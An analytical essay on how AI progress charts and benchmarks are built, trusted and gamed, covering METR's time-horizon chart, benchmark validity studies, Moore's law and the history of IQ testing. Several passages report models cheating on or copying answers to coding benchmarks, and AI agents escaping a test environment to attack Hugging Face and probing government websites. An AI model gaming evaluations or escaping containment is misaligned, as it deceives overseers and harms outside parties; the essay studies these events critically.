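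In *Pomo Periscope VI* (2006), Foss objects that counterperformativity is a convenient excuse, because it lets people attribute a model's failed predictions, as well as its successful ones, to the model's use. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* defines the term more narrowly, requiring that using the model undermine the model's own assumptions. This answers the logical objection, but it is hard to prove that a model's use had that effect. For example, in 1987 many funds used a strategy derived from option theory that required them to sell as prices fell. Their selling probably added to the fall, but markets also crashed in countries where few funds used the strategy.

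### Constructed, interested and false

Three claims about a number often get run together:

- It is *constructed*: it depends on human choices.
- It is *interested*: somebody benefits from it.
- It is *false*: it misstates the thing it claims to measure.

A number can be both constructed and true, as measurement specialists say of their own work. George Bohrnstedt called measures "social constructs" while discussing the physical sciences, in a talk summarised in the National Academies' *Measurement in the Social Sciences*. Once people have settled what counts as a metre or as unemployment, the length of a table or the number of unemployed people is a matter of fact.

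A number can serve someone's interests and still be accurate. In the late nineteenth century, scientists argued fiercely over the standard unit of electrical resistance, the ohm. Porter says that the British effectively won and that this gave British manufacturers an advantage, but that doesn't make measurements in ohms wrong. Self-interested criticism can even improve a number. The utilities had selfish reasons to attack the Corps of Engineers, but their point about daily variation in demand was fair. Powerful interests also don't always get the figures they want. Campbell (1969) noted in *Reforms as Experiments* that American unemployment and cost-of-living indices had embarrassed the governments that published them.

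False numbers don't need an interested party. METR's curve-fitting mistake was an ordinary bug.

A critic who shows that a chart depends on choices, or that an AI company profits from it, hasn't shown that any point on it is wrong. But the critic may still have given readers a good reason to believe the chart less, because a set of accurate numbers can mislead. Porter gives the example of Donald Trump, who realised that the United States could lower its measured Covid rate by testing less, though every confirmed case in the lower count would have been real.

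The general argument is about selection, and a little probability makes it precise. Suppose you think there is an even chance that AI ability is rising as fast as some people claim. If it is, a given set of test tasks will produce a steep line 90% of the time. If it isn't, the tasks will produce one 30% of the time anyway, through quirks in the choice of tasks. Seeing a steep line should then raise your confidence to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. Now suppose that the chart's maker tried several sets of tasks and showed you only one that gave a steep line:

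| Sets of tasks tried | Chance of a steep line to publish if the claim is true | If the claim is false | Your confidence should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 66% | 60% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 97% | 51% |

The published chart looks the same in every row and contains no errors. The rows differ in how much freedom the maker had and how they used it, so readers have reason to ask who chose the tasks and what they stood to gain. If the maker would have published a steep line whether or not the claim was true, the chart is almost no evidence for the claim. The calculation exaggerates the effect by assuming that the sets of tasks are independent, but the direction is right.

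Goodhart's law adds a problem for forecasters, who need the link between a test and the ability it measures to hold in the future as well as in the past. If companies start training models to do well on the test, scores can keep rising along a straight line after the ability has begun to lag. A forecast of the ability based on those scores would then be wrong, even if every score were correct.

Both arguments are reasons to trust a chart less, and how much less should depend on the details. People choose the tasks in every test, so a useful critic names a particular choice, explains which way it pushes the result and, if possible, shows how far. The reanalysis of METR's human completion times did this, and it gives anyone worried about those times less reason to doubt the slope. METR also published its old and new suites side by side, which limits the kind of selection in the table.

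Admitting that numbers depend on choices need not weaken a field. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, points to environmental risk assessment, where nobody doubts that values and assumptions affect the calculations. According to the review, the field is stronger for admitting this, because nobody suspects it of hiding its weaknesses.

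## What has research on AI benchmarks as social institutions found?

Benchmarks now have some of the official standing that Porter described for cost-benefit analysis. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI companies cite benchmark scores to sell models, and that the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Researchers in computer science, philosophy, and science and technology studies have begun to study benchmarks as institutions. Some do quantitative work, such as counting how many benchmarks come with evidence that they measure what their makers say they do, while others interpret how competition over scores affects a field.

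### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes a passage in which they say that the question comes up when people treat a test as a measure of some quality that is not "operationally defined". Reasoning is such a quality, because there is no agreed procedure for measuring it as there is for height. A test-maker therefore has to give evidence that the scores reflect reasoning, for example by showing that they correlate with other things that good reasoning should affect.

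A test can fail to measure what it is meant to measure even when every score is correct. Eriksson and colleagues describe a program that seemed very good at spotting collapsed lungs on X-rays. It was really detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition, which were visible in most of the positive images. When researchers removed the images with drains, the program's performance fell by more than 20%.

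Branford and Kraft recommend a scheme by Wallach and colleagues (2025) that separates four levels of measurement. METR's time horizon fits it like this:

| Level | Meaning | In METR's case |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | The various things people mean by a term | AI's ability to do long pieces of work |
| Systematised concept | One explicit definition, chosen for a purpose | The length of software task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time |
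| Measurement instrument | The test built to fit that definition | The tasks, scoring programs, human timings and fitted curve |
| Measurements | The resulting numbers | About 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 |

METR defines its measure clearly, and its robustness checks mostly concern its measurement method. Better timing or curve-fitting would not resolve Naam's complaint that the chart misrepresents real work.

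### Surveys of the tests themselves

Much of the recent criticism starts from a 2021 paper in which Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued that benchmarks often fail to measure what their makers claim, and that the problem is worst when a benchmark is presented as a measure of general ability. According to Eriksson and colleagues, Raji's group called the "general purpose" label "ultimately dangerous and deceptive", because it hides the subjective choices in the data and encourages people to use models for jobs they can't do.

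A small test can support some general conclusions. A driving test covers only a few streets on one afternoon, but we can learn something from it about how a person drives elsewhere, because examiners know roughly what driving involves and can choose a representative route. But nobody has a list of all the tasks that need intelligence, so nobody can show that a benchmark is a fair sample of them.

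Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks to see how often benchmark-makers deal with these problems. According to Branford and Kraft's summary of the results, more than half of the benchmarks relied on a contested definition of what they measured or gave no definition. Slightly fewer than half reported no validation, whether a reasoned justification or empirical evidence.

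Bean and colleagues' review shows that a large share of benchmarks come with no published reason to think they measure what they are named for. Branford and Kraft conclude that the lack of validation makes many benchmarks "largely useless", which goes further than the review's count supports. The review recorded what benchmark-makers wrote down, and a test may work well without a stated justification or badly with one.

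Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre collected about 100 papers from 2014 to 2024 by following citations to and from well-cited critiques of benchmarks. They sorted the complaints into nine groups, including poor documentation, weak construct validity, commercial incentives and gaming. One of the papers examined 24 leading language-model benchmarks and found that only four supplied scripts for reproducing the results, and no more than ten ran repeated evaluations or reported statistical significance. Another compared medical benchmarks with what clinicians said they needed from AI, and found none for the most urgently requested tasks.

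The review included only papers that mainly discuss the faults of benchmarks, and left out papers that propose new benchmarks. It is therefore a good catalogue of what can go wrong, but it can't show how often each problem occurs.

### What companies choose to announce

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, studied how AI companies present their results. They recorded all 231 benchmarks mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 leading developers released in 2025. They also classified each benchmark by what its creators said it measured.

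Most of the 231 benchmarks (146) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in only one release. The most popular was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, which appeared in 46.8% of the releases analysed. The fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%. If developers chose their tests independently, two random releases would both report AIME 2025 about 22% of the time, and the fifteenth about 3% of the time.

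Developers also labeled the same test as measuring different abilities. The creators of LiveCodeBench built it to test programming, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have called it a test of reasoning, and xAI switched its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Grill's *Constructing Capabilities* examines an earlier example, Google's December 2023 announcement of Gemini Ultra. Google listed a capability called "general" and represented it with one multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, on which Gemini Ultra scored 90% and its rival 86.4%.

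Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks serve less as standard measuring tools than as "flexible narrative devices" for telling a story of progress. The counts fit that conclusion, but they could also be explained by developers selling different products, old tests becoming too easy, and new abilities needing new tests. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to know which results the companies had but left out, and their announcements don't include that information.

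They also report that a growing share of benchmark authors work in industry. Across the whole collection, 43.9% of authors worked in industry and 39% in universities. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33%. This comparison probably overstates the change, because a 2025 benchmark could enter the collection only if a developer adopted it within the year. A company can adopt its own test immediately, while an academic test has to become known first. A more solid finding is that developers scored their own models on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created.

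Criticism of a benchmark doesn't seem to stop developers from citing it. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse examined chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. It estimated that published research directly conflicted with about 29% of their official answers. More than 60% of the mentions of the exam in 2025 announcements came after that. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up about 18% of the exam, so if the rate is similar across those subjects, the disputed answers amount to roughly 5% of the total. That could mislead someone comparing two models a few points apart, but it matters much less to someone watching scores rise from 10% to 50%.

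None of the 231 benchmarks in the study tested for bias or safety problems. Developers usually publish such results in longer technical documents, which the study did not cover.

### How researchers use leaderboards

For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, all students or postdocs, about how they choose models. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues. Seven wanted leaderboards, which are public rankings of models by score, to show what each model costs to use. All eight preferred rankings based on people's votes to rankings based on fixed tests.

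Sadeghi and colleagues report that all eight people they interviewed distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough way to narrow the choice. Their own coding of the interviews doesn't support this for all eight. It records this kind of scepticism in six people and use of leaderboards as a filter in three, while five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study. Some participants also knew the interviewer beforehand, and the researchers say the sample is too small for general conclusions.

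All three researchers in natural language processing, which deals with text and speech, said that reviewers expect papers to compare their methods with the top-ranked models. Those who studied human–computer interaction, computer systems or privacy reported no such pressure. If larger studies confirm this, benchmark scores have much more influence in fields where journal and conference reviewers expect these comparisons than in other fields.

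### Benchmarking as a competition

In *AI as a Sport*, Orr and Kang (2024) trace the origins of this kind of enforcement through three episodes: a handwriting dataset in the 1960s, a US government programme that standardised evaluation in the 1980s, and Netflix's million-dollar prize in the 2000s for a better film-recommendation algorithm. They call the result a sport because participants compete for recognition under standard rules.

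The first episode began when two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, which gave 1,800 characters. Other laboratories asked for copies, and Highleyman offered to mail the dataset to anyone for the cost of copying and shipping. He warned that it was an "unintended, incomplete" and "temporary" standard, but researchers adopted it anyway.

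Orr and Kang describe this as a series of arbitrary choices that people later forgot. But the dataset also helped reveal a weak result. Bledsoe and Browning had reported that their method recognised 78.4% of hand-printed characters. When Highleyman and Kamentsky ran the method on their own data, it recognised 19.6%. Harder samples may explain some of the drop, but nobody could have discovered it while each laboratory used private data. Bledsoe then trained his program on samples from 40 of the writers and tested it on samples from the other ten, probably the first recorded use of separate training and test data. So the competition Orr and Kang criticise grew out of an improvement in scientific method.

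### Settling disputes and expecting more of the same

Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, offers two hypotheses about how benchmarking affects the way a field thinks. The first is that it settles disputes. AI researchers have often fought bitterly over basic ideas, and outsiders have sometimes dismissed the whole field. In 1969, John Pierce, an influential research executive at Bell Labs, accused people working on speech recognition of "glamor" and "deceit" and argued against funding them. Over the next two decades, the field turned to shared tests with automatic scoring, which gave funders numbers to look at. This shift closely matches Porter's account of experts who adopt strict rules when others distrust them.

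The linguist Mark Liberman, whom Campolo cites, recalls that researchers who had resented being graded by funders were soon grading themselves as often as they could. He compared the cycle of adjusting a program and checking its score to gambling. Once everyone accepts a score, researchers can make progress without agreeing on a theory of speech or intelligence, but their disagreements about theory may go unexamined.

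The second hypothesis is that benchmarking makes extrapolation part of how the field thinks about time. Researchers try to beat the "state of the art", the best score so far, and when models near the top score on a test, someone writes a harder one. Campolo argues that people then come to imagine the future as a series of small gains on the present, which he considers a surprisingly conservative view for such an ambitious field.

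This describes people who climb leaderboards better than it describes extrapolators, who often expect the future to be very different from the present. Campolo acknowledges that expectations of superintelligence exist uneasily alongside the culture he describes. He presents both ideas as hypotheses for others to develop. Interviews or evidence of how researchers plan their work would help test them.

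Replacing old tests affects how progress looks. Researchers usually introduce a benchmark when current models do badly on it and lose interest once models do well, so its scores usually rise while people are paying attention to it. A chart of many such rises looks like relentless progress whether each one took six months or six years. The time each rise takes is informative, but comparing rises across tests also requires a common scale, which METR and Epoch try to provide.

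### Benchmarking as oppression

Branford and Kraft make the harshest criticism of benchmarking. They argue that it involves four of the five "faces" of oppression identified by the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, and they largely set aside the fifth, violence.

| Young's term | Meaning | Claim about benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | One group captures the benefits of another's work | Researchers work to improve scores on tests they did not choose, and rich companies turn the gains into products |
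| Marginalisation | A group cannot take a useful part | Poorer laboratories and work on less-studied languages get little recognition |
| Powerlessness | People take part without a say in the rules | Data workers follow their clients' instructions, and the public has to take scores on trust |
| Cultural imperialism | One group's outlook becomes the norm | Tests built largely on Western material define what counts as a correct answer |

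They call this an avoidable structural injustice. Nobody designed the system to harm anyone, and most people in it mean well, but the companies that could change it have not done so.

Kraft and others examined 20 question-answering datasets and found that several contained too many questions about men and Western places. The claim that such tests cause developers to build biased models is less certain. The proposed mechanism, that developers won't pay for data about other regions if it doesn't raise their scores, is plausible, but Branford and Kraft do not measure it. Developers could also neglect those regions because they expect fewer paying customers there.

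Public tests can also help outsiders. Highleyman's data cost almost nothing to obtain, and a little-known laboratory can attract worldwide attention by beating a famous one on the same test. The high cost of training a leading model would exclude most universities even if leaderboards disappeared. The interviews by Sadeghi and colleagues suggest that pressure to chase top scores varies a good deal between fields. Young's framework seems to fit best the low-paid workers who write and label test data. It fits qualified researchers less well because, as Branford and Kraft recognise, Young's category of powerlessness mainly concerns people who lack professional status.

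Their example of a conflict of interest is convincing without any theory of oppression. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and OpenAI and Epoch AI kept the arrangement quiet until OpenAI used the test to promote its o3 model in December 2024. Epoch also produces the ECI, so people who rely on it have good reason to want such arrangements disclosed from the start.

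### Hardt's defence

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt lists the standard complaints about benchmarks, including bias, gaming, exploited workers and a built-in advantage for large companies, and writes, "All of this is true." He still thinks benchmarks drove much of the progress in machine learning.

Hardt's main example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used throughout the 2010s to compare image recognition programs. According to statistical theory, a test set should stay locked away, because people who keep checking their scores will eventually fit their programs to its quirks. Researchers instead put the test sets online and competed on them for years, which in theory should soon have made the scores mean little. Hardt writes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did".

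He has evidence for this beyond the general success of AI. Models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, as on ImageNet, and their ImageNet ranking carries over well to many other datasets. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, a set of messy web images they had built to differ from ImageNet, the models ranked in the same order. Scores did not carry over, even between similar datasets.

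The historical claim is harder to establish. Nobody can rerun the 2010s without ImageNet, and computing power was also growing quickly, so it may explain some of the progress. Branford and Kraft face the same difficulty when they suggest that benchmarks have kept the field from better lines of research. Hardt himself calls the success of benchmarks an observation made in hindsight, not a scientific lesson.

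He also doesn't claim that the old stability has lasted. Language models learn from huge amounts of internet text, so a weaker model may beat a stronger one because it has seen more text like the test. Developers now combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding weak models to such a ranking can change the order of the top models.

### Does a weak benchmark spoil a trend?

Extrapolators often reply that no single benchmark matters much, because many different ones point the same way. This is a good reply if the benchmarks have different faults. Suppose each of *n* tests misstates a model's ability by an amount that is typically *s* points, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two tests. The typical error of their average is then

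*s*√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

With *s* at 10 points, this gives:

| Number of tests | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | Partly shared errors (ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| 40 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.5 |

Averaging many benchmarks nearly cancels their unrelated errors but not the errors they share. Popular benchmarks share some leanings. Ten of the 15 that Baack and colleagues found most popular include mathematics, and most of the safety tests and language-model evaluations covered by Eriksson and colleagues are in English. An average of such tests can therefore precisely measure something narrower than general ability.

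A shared error affects a trend only if it changes over time. Suppose an index rises 14 points a year, and four of those points come from developers getting better at the style of question that benchmarks use. A three-year forecast of the underlying ability would be 12 points too high. Counting the benchmarks that lack a clear definition can't show whether this is happening.

A mislabelled test can still be useful for tracking a trend. Ren and colleagues, in a study cited by Eriksson and colleagues, found that many popular safety benchmarks closely track general capability. A higher score on one of these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a model has become safer, since a more capable model would score higher anyway. But the finding also suggests that tests with very different names respond to some of the same improvements, which is what an index of overall capability needs.

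The best evidence that benchmarks work is about how they rank models, and it comes mainly from image recognition. Extrapolating a trend also requires knowing how far apart the models are, and Lewis doubts that any benchmark can measure this. Hardt's finding that scores don't carry over from one dataset to another gives that doubt some support. If METR or Epoch misjudges these distances, the forecast date could be wrong even if every model is ranked correctly.

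## Do AI progress curves help to make themselves true?

People who see a progress chart may act on it in ways that change how fast the technology improves. The best-documented example is Moore's law, which began as one engineer's projection and became something close to a production schedule for the chip industry.

### How Moore's law became a schedule

In April 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research and development at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, published an article in *Electronics* projecting how complex chips would become over the next ten years. According to the Computer History Museum's *Moore's Law@50*, he first wrote it as an internal document meant to encourage Fairchild's customers to use the most advanced chips in their new computers.

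Moore originally predicted that complexity would double every year. In 1975, by then at Intel, he lowered the future rate to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Over a decade, the first rate gives a 1,024-fold increase and the second a 32-fold one.

A chipmaker can't keep to either pace on its own, because it needs new materials and new machines for printing circuits, and its suppliers must have them ready at about the same time. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a business history of Fairchild and Intel, argues that this is why Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry. They also set up national and later international "roadmaps", which laid out the direction and pace of innovation for everyone.

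*International Technology Roadmaps*, a chapter published by the National Academies, shows what such a plan looked like in the 1990s. Factories were making memory chips with features 0.5 micrometres wide, and plants under construction would move to 0.35 and 0.25 before the end of the decade. Each step shrinks the width by about 30%, which cuts a component's area by about half, so twice as many fit in the same space. A list of feature sizes by year is therefore Moore's law written as a timetable. Suppliers who read it knew what to have ready and that their competitors had read it too.

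Moore himself came to think that his law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", as quoted in van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*. In MacKenzie's terms this would be Barnesian performativity, in which using a model makes the world more like the model.

There are reasons to doubt that Moore's law simply made itself true. Mollick (2006) found glowing accounts of the law as a self-fulfilling prophecy "curiously out of place" beside its actual performance. People have also kept rewriting the law so that it stays accurate, as IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* points out. Moore himself changed it in 1975. Some targets also failed, such as the international roadmap's figures for how fast chips would run, which its 2007 edition cut sharply.

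A shared target probably helped chipmakers and their suppliers advance together at a pace that physics and money allowed. When the target was too ambitious, the industry changed it. Nobody knows how much slower chips would have improved without a shared target, because no other chip industry developed without a roadmap.

### Spending to keep the line rising

AI companies and their suppliers have no joint roadmap of this kind, so a chart would have to influence them one decision at a time. Kevin Roose of the New York Times wrote that AI companies have fought to beat each other's time horizons on METR's chart, and have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of keeping the line going up. In the same article, which also ran in The Star as *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), he thought it might be "only a slight exaggeration" to say that the chart was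 holding up the global stock market.

In the article, Roose describes company chiefs who changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments, but doesn't link any particular investment to the chart.

At least one large investor has used METR's chart to persuade others. Sequoia Capital's *2026*, an essay the venture capital firm published in January 2026, called the performance of AI agents on long tasks the "one exponential curve to bet on". It extrapolated METR's seven-month doubling time in task length to agents that reliably do a day's work by 2028, a year's by 2034 and a century's by 2037, and urged company founders to build for that future. It is less clear whether the chart changed Sequoia's own investments, since a year earlier the firm was already calling reasoning models the most important new frontier in AI.

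*Measuring is not enough anymore*, a LessWrong post by someone who wrote a task for METR's test, argues that the chart of its results both predicts progress and causes it, as Moore's law did. The author now regrets some of that work. The post argues that investors and AI companies can use the chart more easily than the public can, so it probably increases the danger that METR set out to measure. The strongest counterargument the author gives is that governments learn from the chart too, and the post cites an article in which the Center for AI Policy called for "proactive governance". The author is unsure of the overall effect.

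One reader correctly replied that METR released the chart on 19 March 2025, so it could not have affected any model released before then. It therefore could not have started the faster growth in time horizons, which began around early 2024. The reader added that scaling laws, like the one Kaplan's team measured, don't depend on anyone's will. That is only partly right, because a developer can use a scaling law to predict what more compute will achieve, but somebody still has to decide to pay for it.

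The best evidence on what drives the recent pace of AI progress comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which ran from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was sure that faster growth in compute had not caused Anthropic's speed-up. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it was very unsure of that figure. If METR is right, heavy spending keeps the trend going but does not explain why it has become steeper at Anthropic.

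Outsiders can't check this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says the company took out most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so investors had an obvious interest in a finding about its rate of progress.

Spending more on computing can also raise a score without improving the model. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles in December 2024 by using $456,000 of computing, or $4,560 a puzzle. A person can solve one for about $5. A chart of scores that leaves out the cost per task would count some of this spending as progress in ability.

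### Training for the test

A developer can raise a model's score by training it on tasks like those in the test. The model often gains a real skill, but that skill may not extend much beyond that type of task. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, but Newsroom America reports that it is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

AI companies would probably concentrate on coding even if METR had never published its chart, because they can sell coding tools and train cheaply on problems that a program can grade. *Measuring is not enough anymore* asserts that AI companies also treat higher time horizons as a goal in themselves, but gives no evidence.

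Scores that rise because models have seen the answers are a worse problem for a forecaster. OpenAI documented this problem in February 2026 in an audit of SWE-bench Verified, then the standard test of programming ability. The benchmark consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model reads the description of a problem and writes a fix, which hidden tests check.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the test caused a slowdown in progress, after the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some hidden tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned, so they rejected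 working solutions.

That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the test. If a model with no inside knowledge failed all of them, its score could not go above about 84%. Part of the slowdown may therefore have come from the test.

OpenAI also noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its staff considered almost impossible. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, about the same as the six-month rise in the best score. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included details from the software's release notes, which revealed what the hidden tests would check.

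To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 rounds per problem. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description. A second model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen in training, and stopped reporting them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the test "Flawed".

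OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had introduced it as resistant to contamination, the leaking of test material into training data. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation in July. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the full set, found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

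These flaws alone can't explain the rise. Even if the early model passed none of the broken tasks and the later one passed them all, which is the case least favourable to real progress, the early model solved 33% of the sound tasks (23.3 out of every 70) and the later one solved 72% (50.3 out of every 70). The pass rate on sound tasks must therefore have more than doubled.

Some of that improvement could still come from copying, because OpenAI's second audit looked for broken tasks, not leaked answers. Its earlier checks had found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, but less than in SWE-bench Verified. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

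Researchers don't have a reliable way to correct for this. Notes from the Circus cites a review of 55 studies in which contamination inflated scores by about 6% to 40%, and methods for detecting it in training data did little better than guessing. METR's results have a related problem, since its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how it counts runs in which the model cheated.

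The audits also show that leaked answers make models look better than they are, while tests that reject good solutions make them look worse. A forecaster who extrapolates from such a benchmark could therefore overestimate or underestimate progress, and which error matters more may change from year to year. These errors affect more than marketing, because OpenAI uses benchmark results in its decisions about safety and releases.

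### Warnings that defeat themselves

An alarming forecast can also prove wrong because people took it seriously. After METR's report on Anthropic, thezvi wrote that, based on a simple extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help, might be less than a year away. He added that "the labs could choose to stop", and he plainly hoped they would.

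Calls for restraint were common in 2026. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* describes growing support for "deliberate pacing", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a slower pace in September.

OpenAI did suspend one kind of training for two weeks in August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In July, a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026), the Associated Press linked a wider pause in September to agents that had probed US government websites.

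The companies behind these pauses were reacting to things their systems had already done, not to trend lines. Forecasts may have made managers quicker to treat an incident as a warning, but showing that would take internal records or candid interviews. There is also no sign yet that the calls slowed progress. In October 2026, METR still found that Anthropic was progressing much faster than it had earlier.

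A short pause would not show up on METR's chart. If time horizons double every 110 days, stopping all progress for two weeks lowers later horizons by about 8%, far less than the uncertainty in a single measurement. A six-month stop would lower them by a factor of about three, which would show up if the stop affected every leading developer.

Forecasters can deal with this by stating their conditions, for example that horizons will reach a working month in 2027 if developers keep increasing compute at the present rate. They also need to say in advance what would count as a slowdown, because otherwise anyone whose forecast fails can claim that the warning worked.

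### What this means for an extrapolator

If investors spend more on computers because the progress curve is rising, their spending helps keep it rising, and a forecaster who extrapolated the curve will have been right. But the forecast then depends on investors continuing to spend, so it doesn't support the idea that progress is inevitable.

A small model shows why this matters. Let *g* be the number of times the horizon doubles in a year, and *u* the number of doublings there would be if nobody reacted to the chart. Suppose that seeing progress leads to extra spending, which adds a further fraction *f* of *g*. Then *g* = *u* + *fg*, which gives

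*g* = *u*/(1 − *f*)

Two very different worlds can produce the same chart. Suppose that in each of them research becomes harder and *u* falls by one:

| | Doublings a year now | Doublings a year afterwards | New doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reacts to the chart (*u* = 3, *f* = 0) | 3 | 2 | 6 months |
| Investors react to it (*u* = 2, *f* = 1/3) | 3 | 1.5 | 8 months |

The two trends have identical past data, but the one that depends on investors slows down more after disappointing progress, because the disappointment also reduces spending. It would also speed up more after good news. Real investors react late and unevenly, so the numbers are only an illustration. Still, a long straight trend line is weaker evidence of stability if the trend depends partly on investors' confidence that it will continue.

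Scores that rise through leaked answers are a different matter, because there Goodhart's law applies and a correct forecast of the score can be a wrong forecast of the ability. Several kinds of evidence would help to show which of these things is happening:

| What may be happening | What would show it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Investors follow the chart | Spending plans or share prices that change just after METR publishes | Press reports and essays by investors |
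| Developers train on similar tasks | Large gains on tasks that a program can mark and small gains elsewhere | METR's judgement tasks and Naam's workplace figures |
| Models have seen the answers | Much lower scores on new, private tasks of equal difficulty | OpenAI's two audits and the copying found on SWE-Bench Pro |
| Warnings lead to restraint | Delays that developers attribute to forecasts, followed by slower progress | Pauses that followed incidents |

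Outsiders could study share prices now, although other AI news often arrives on the same day. They could also write new tasks and keep them private. That would detect leaked answers but not training on similar tasks, which can improve performance on the new tasks too. To tell how much a test has shaped training, researchers would need records of what the developers trained on and why, which only the developers have.

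## Does measuring machine intelligence inherit the history of IQ testing and race science?

Psychologists were combining scores from many mental tests into one number, and governments were basing decisions on it, decades before anyone gave such tests to computers. Some of those psychologists wanted to show that certain races and classes were born inferior. Several critics of quantification argue that AI researchers who try to measure "general intelligence" have inherited part of that project. Some AI indices also use statistics that psychologists developed for mental tests.

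### From Galton to *The Bell Curve*

*The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) traces the idea of measuring intelligence to the English scientist Francis Galton. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Galton argued that people inherit their mental ability and that it determines their success. He believed the poor were poor because they were less intelligent. He later coined "eugenics" for the attempt to improve a population by influencing who has children.

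In 1905, the French psychologist Alfred Binet designed the first test that resembled a modern IQ test. It was meant to find children who had fallen so far behind that they needed special education, and he did not intend it for fine rankings. Lewis Terman, a Stanford psychologist and eugenicist, published an expanded version in 1916. He predicted that experiments would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence".

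During the First World War, American psychologists, including allies of Terman, tested 1.75 million army recruits. One of them, Carl Brigham, used the results in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923) to rank "Nordic" people at the top and Black Americans at the bottom. Immigrants who had lived in the United States longer also scored better. An obvious explanation is that they had learned the language and customs that the tests assumed, but Brigham concluded that the newer immigrants came from worse stock.

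Brigham later admitted that his analysis was baseless. Cave writes that by then it had helped to perpetuate racial segregation and bring in much stricter immigration laws. Scholars dispute its effect on immigration law. Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein argued in 1983 that Congress paid little attention to the tests when it passed the restrictive law of 1924.

Herrnstein also wrote *The Bell Curve* (1994) with Charles Murray. The book argued that intelligence increasingly determines Americans' place in society, and that genes might explain part of the average difference in IQ between racial groups. In December 1994 the *Wall Street Journal* published *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, a response to the book's critics that the psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted and 52 researchers signed. It defined intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning,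 solving problems and learning from experience. It also held that genes might contribute to racial differences in IQ, a view that mainstream science now rejects.

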